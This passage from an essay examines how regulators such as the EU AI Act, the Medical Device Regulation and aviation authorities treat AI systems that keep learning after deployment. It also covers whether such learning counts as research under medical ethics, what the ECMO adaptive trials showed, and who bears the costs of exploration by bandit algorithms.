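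The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these requirements to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The Act allows more experimentation before a product reaches the market. Under Article 60, providers can test some high-risk systems in real conditions for up to six months, extendable once by another six months. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions address the two main problems with exploration, which are irreversible harm and lack of consent. But Article 60 covers areas listed in the Act, such as hiring, while a medical device would normally need a clinical investigation under device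 law.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies alongside the AI Act. It requires software to perform repeatably and reliably for its intended use, and requires manufacturers to keep risks acceptable relative to the benefits. If a notified body (an organisation that assesses devices before sale) has certified a device's technical documentation, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The Regulation as adopted has no equivalent of the FDA's change plan. A planned update could therefore be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act and still need approval as a change to a medical device.

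### Learning in flight

Aviation authorities are stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed in service. An airline can collect data in flight, but the developer has to train the next version on the ground and have it approved. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation, and starts with learned AI.

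Fixed models suit the way aviation regulators judge safety. On large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would expect one such failure in 20 years. If an update made the failure ten times more likely, the fleet would expect one every two years, so regulators could not detect the change by waiting for accidents. They need evidence about the exact version on board before the aircraft takes off.

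Adaptation in flight has also caused harm before. In 1967 an X-15, an American experimental rocket plane, broke up and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. Its control system adjusted its own responses as flight conditions changed. After Adams recovered from a spin, the system entered an oscillation that kept its responses too strong and prevented it from controlling the dive. The system was a simple adaptive controller, not a neural network, but the plane broke up before the controller could recover from its loss of performance.

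### The argument that continued learning is research

The FDA and its European counterparts mainly regulate the product, while research ethics concerns the people whose treatment provides the information. Sparrow and colleagues argue that patients are research subjects when a medical system keeps learning from them.

The Belmont Report, an influential statement of research ethics written by a US commission in the 1970s, defines medical practice as interventions designed solely to help an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge. The distinction matters because a researcher has a reason to act in ways that do not serve the patient.

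Sparrow and colleagues agree with earlier work by McCradden and colleagues that the initial training of a medical model on patients' data is research. They conclude that learning after release is research too, because the system continues to collect data and adjust its model by essentially the same process. The weak point in this argument is the idea that an adjusted model counts as generalisable knowledge. Doctors also learn from each patient and treat the next one differently, and nobody expects them to get ethics approval for that. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to identify what hypothesis a neural network is testing, but they see this as a reason for caution.

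The next premise is that the system learns from a patient's data for the sake of other patients, since in most cases the patient would get the same benefit from a locked copy that did not learn from their data. This is true of a single patient on a single day, but the system may work well that day only because it learned from earlier patients. Faden, Kass and colleagues use a similar idea in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013) to argue that patients have some obligation to contribute to learning that improves care.

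Sparrow and colleagues also argue that learning brings in a third party with its own interests, the manufacturer. It profits when its product improves, so it has a reason to encourage doctors to use the system on patients who do not need it. People with rare conditions are at particular risk because their data are especially valuable. The manufacturer might also exclude patients who would benefit from the system but whose data would not help improve it.

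The learning can also cause harm. The system may pick up false associations, and patients may have to undergo extra tests to supply it with data. Even an improvement can be dangerous if doctors do not know about it, since they may trust the new version too little or rely on it in the wrong cases. Sparrow and colleagues argue that an FDA-approved plan does not remove these risks, since the plan exists because there are risks to manage. They add that the manufacturer's conflict of interest would remain even if there were no risks.

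They make an exception for a device that learns only from one patient for that patient's benefit, such as an implant that gets better at predicting its owner's epileptic seizures. The exception ends if the manufacturer uses the results to improve other people's devices.

The main opposing view is that the distinction between research and practice should not determine who needs protection. Faden, Kass and colleagues would instead base the level of oversight on the risks, burdens and benefits of each learning activity. Others might classify continued learning as quality improvement, which hospitals can often carry out without research review. Sparrow and colleagues concede that this classification is more plausible when a system learns from one hospital's patients to improve care at that hospital. But they object that many systems spread what they learn to all their users, and that the distinction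 between research and practice still protects patients from exploitation.

Sparrow and colleagues treat both exploration and learning from the results of ordinary care as research, but their case is much stronger for exploration. If a system recommends the treatment that currently looks best and records what happens, the patient loses some privacy but gets the same treatment as with a locked system. If it recommends a treatment because the result will be informative, it is doing what a trial does, and the patient has a strong claim to the same protection as a trial participant. An ethics board could reasonably require much less for learning from ordinary care.

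If a system learns a false association from Monday's patients, the update harms the people who come on Tuesday. Monday's patients can consent to the use of their own data but not to a risk that falls on others. Ethics review would therefore have to cover the release of the updated system as well as data collection.

Sparrow and colleagues find pooled learning especially hard to justify. Suppose two hospitals train a shared system, and an update raises its accuracy from 80% to 85% for the 900 patients at one and lowers it from 80% to 70% for the 100 at the other. Overall accuracy rises to 83.5%, so a constraint on average accuracy would allow the update. The smaller hospital's patients have accepted the burdens of research that makes care worse for people like them. According to Sparrow and colleagues, this uses them merely as a means to help others. The smaller hospital could avoid the harm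 by keeping the old version, but then its patients would get no benefit from the data they supplied.

Treating all continued learning as research would be burdensome. Hospitals often use diagnostic software without formal consent, and Sparrow and colleagues accept that requiring written consent could make some systems impractical. They suggest that ethics boards decide case by case whether spoken consent is enough or whether to waive consent. Another option they give is to let only some devices learn, treat those as research, and then pass the results on to the rest. Software companies already stage releases in a similar way, but here the first group would know it was taking part in an experiment.

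### What the ECMO trials learned, and at whose expense

Research ethics permits doctors to give some patients a treatment that may prove worse. The usual justification is equipoise, which the philosopher Benjamin Freedman defined in 1987 as genuine disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. If the profession is divided, a doctor who prefers one treatment can still enroll a patient in the trial without knowingly giving them inferior care. The patient must also understand this uncertainty and consent to take part.

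A stopping rule sets out in advance when the evidence is strong enough to end the trial. Without one, researchers could keep checking until chance produced the result they wanted. If they check five times and use the usual 5% threshold each time, the probability of finding a difference where none exists rises to about 14%. Most stopping rules therefore require very strong evidence at the early checks. An independent committee usually sees the results first, so that the doctors who enrol patients do not know which treatment is ahead.

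These protections can conflict, as they did in a trial of ECMO, a type of heart-lung machine, for newborns with severe lung failure. By the early 1980s Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan had good results with ECMO and expected about four in five such infants to die without it. They wanted a randomised trial but did not want to assign half the infants to a treatment they believed was worse. So they used randomised play-the-winner, a method that makes each new patient more likely to be assigned to the treatment that is doing better.

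The method works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and a random draw decides which the first infant receives. The researchers then add a ball for that treatment if the infant survives, or for the other treatment if the infant dies. The first infant received ECMO and survived, which raised the next infant's chance of ECMO to two in three. The second infant drew standard care and died, so the urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for standard care. The next ten infants all received ECMO and survived.

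The trial thus gave 11 infants ECMO and one standard care, whereas an equal division would have given six standard care. But it could show very little about what would have happened without ECMO. A single death is consistent with almost any death rate, and if that infant was sicker than the others, it might have died even with ECMO. The ECMO results were also less certain than they looked. If the true death rate with ECMO had been 24%, all 11 infants would still have survived about 5% of the time.

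Even the statistical analysis was disputed. If one of the 12 infants was going to die with either treatment, and each was equally likely to be the one on standard care, the chance of this result was one in 12, or about 8%. But the urn made assignment to ECMO more and more likely as the trial went on, so the infants did not have equal chances of receiving standard care. Statisticians accounted for this in different ways and reached different levels of significance. Because the allocation shifted, any change over time in the infants' condition or in hospital care could also look like an effect of ECMO.

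A second trial, which O'Rourke and colleagues reported in 1989, used a fixed rule. Doctors in Boston assigned infants at random until four had died on one treatment, then gave the other treatment to all later infants. All nine infants assigned to ECMO in the first stage survived, as did six of the ten on standard care. In the second stage, 19 of 20 survived with ECMO. Survival on standard care was much higher than the predicted rate of about one in five, which shows how misleading a comparison with past patients can be. The doctors asked for consent only from parents whose infants were assigned ECMO, so the parents of the four who died on standard care had not agreed to the experiment.

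A conventional trial in the United Kingdom, published in 1996, settled the question for many doctors. It stopped early when the difference in death rates became clear. Thirty of the 93 infants assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to standard care. If the standard-care group had had the ECMO group's death rate, about 24 more infants would have lived.

The Michigan team was right about ECMO, but that did not make the later trials unnecessary. Doctors have also been confident about treatments that turned out to be harmful, and a trial with only one infant on standard care could not rule out that ECMO was another. The stronger criticism is that other designs could have provided better evidence with less harm to patients. For example, a minimum share of patients on each treatment, combined with an early stopping rule, would have produced a real comparison in Michigan without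 requiring equal groups throughout.

Bandit algorithms have the same strength and weakness as the urn. They quickly move users to the option that seems better, which leaves little evidence about the other one. A learner that follows the Lai–Robbins formula also never stops trying the worse option entirely, and in medicine those late trials would violate equipoise. A developer could add a stopping rule, but would then need another way to notice if the rejected option later became better.

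### Who bears the cost of exploration

The infants in these trials could not benefit from the results, and early users of a learning system often can't benefit from what it learns from them. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. If the coding assistant from the earlier example tries the worse editing style 490 times, and only on customers with free accounts, those customers bear the whole loss of 49 kept edits, while paying customers get an assistant that has already learned which style is better.

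Raghavan and colleagues also proved that the presence of a majority group can make a system perform worse for a minority, even though the system can apply what it learns from one to the other. In their example, a system recommends routes to drivers who cross one of two bridges. Under a standard exploring algorithm, regret on the minority grows like √T when the algorithm serves both groups but stays bounded when it serves the minority alone. They showed that, in a certain sense, no algorithm can avoid such effects on every problem.

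A minority of patients can end up doing most of a learning system's exploration. Suppose most patients can take only drug A, while a minority can take either A or B. The majority's results leave little uncertainty about A, so an algorithm that favours uncertain options will tend to send the minority to B, even if A looks slightly better for them.

Requiring each group's loss to stay small would limit this but would not make the distribution fair. A developer could also recruit volunteers who know they may get worse results, compensate them, or rotate the trials so that no group always goes first. A long-standing principle of medical research ethics is that the people who bear a study's risks should belong to a population that stands to benefit from it. This principle does not forbid testing a drug on people with a rare disease when the results will help others with that disease, but it would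 count against testing an assistant on free accounts if only paying customers will receive the improved version.

If users are diverse enough for a greedy learner to do well, no one needs to experience worse performance from exploration. A developer should therefore have to show that exploration is necessary before deciding who will take part in it.

Refusing to learn also harms people. If the British trial had not taken place, some later infants would have received standard care and died when ECMO could have saved them. These deaths are harder to see than those in a trial because nobody can name the infants who would have lived. The researchers whose study Eglovitch reports make a milder version of this point when they call the low use of the FDA's change plans a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. A patient is also harmed when a monitor misses an emergency that an updated version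 would have detected.

The interests of later users can justify a small, reversible loss to people who have agreed to it. The justification is weaker when the loss is a death or when the person who bears it was never asked. If a system will serve enough future users, their total benefit can make almost any loss today look small. Without a separate limit on what the system may do to each person, a company with a billion users could justify large losses to current users for a tiny improvement.
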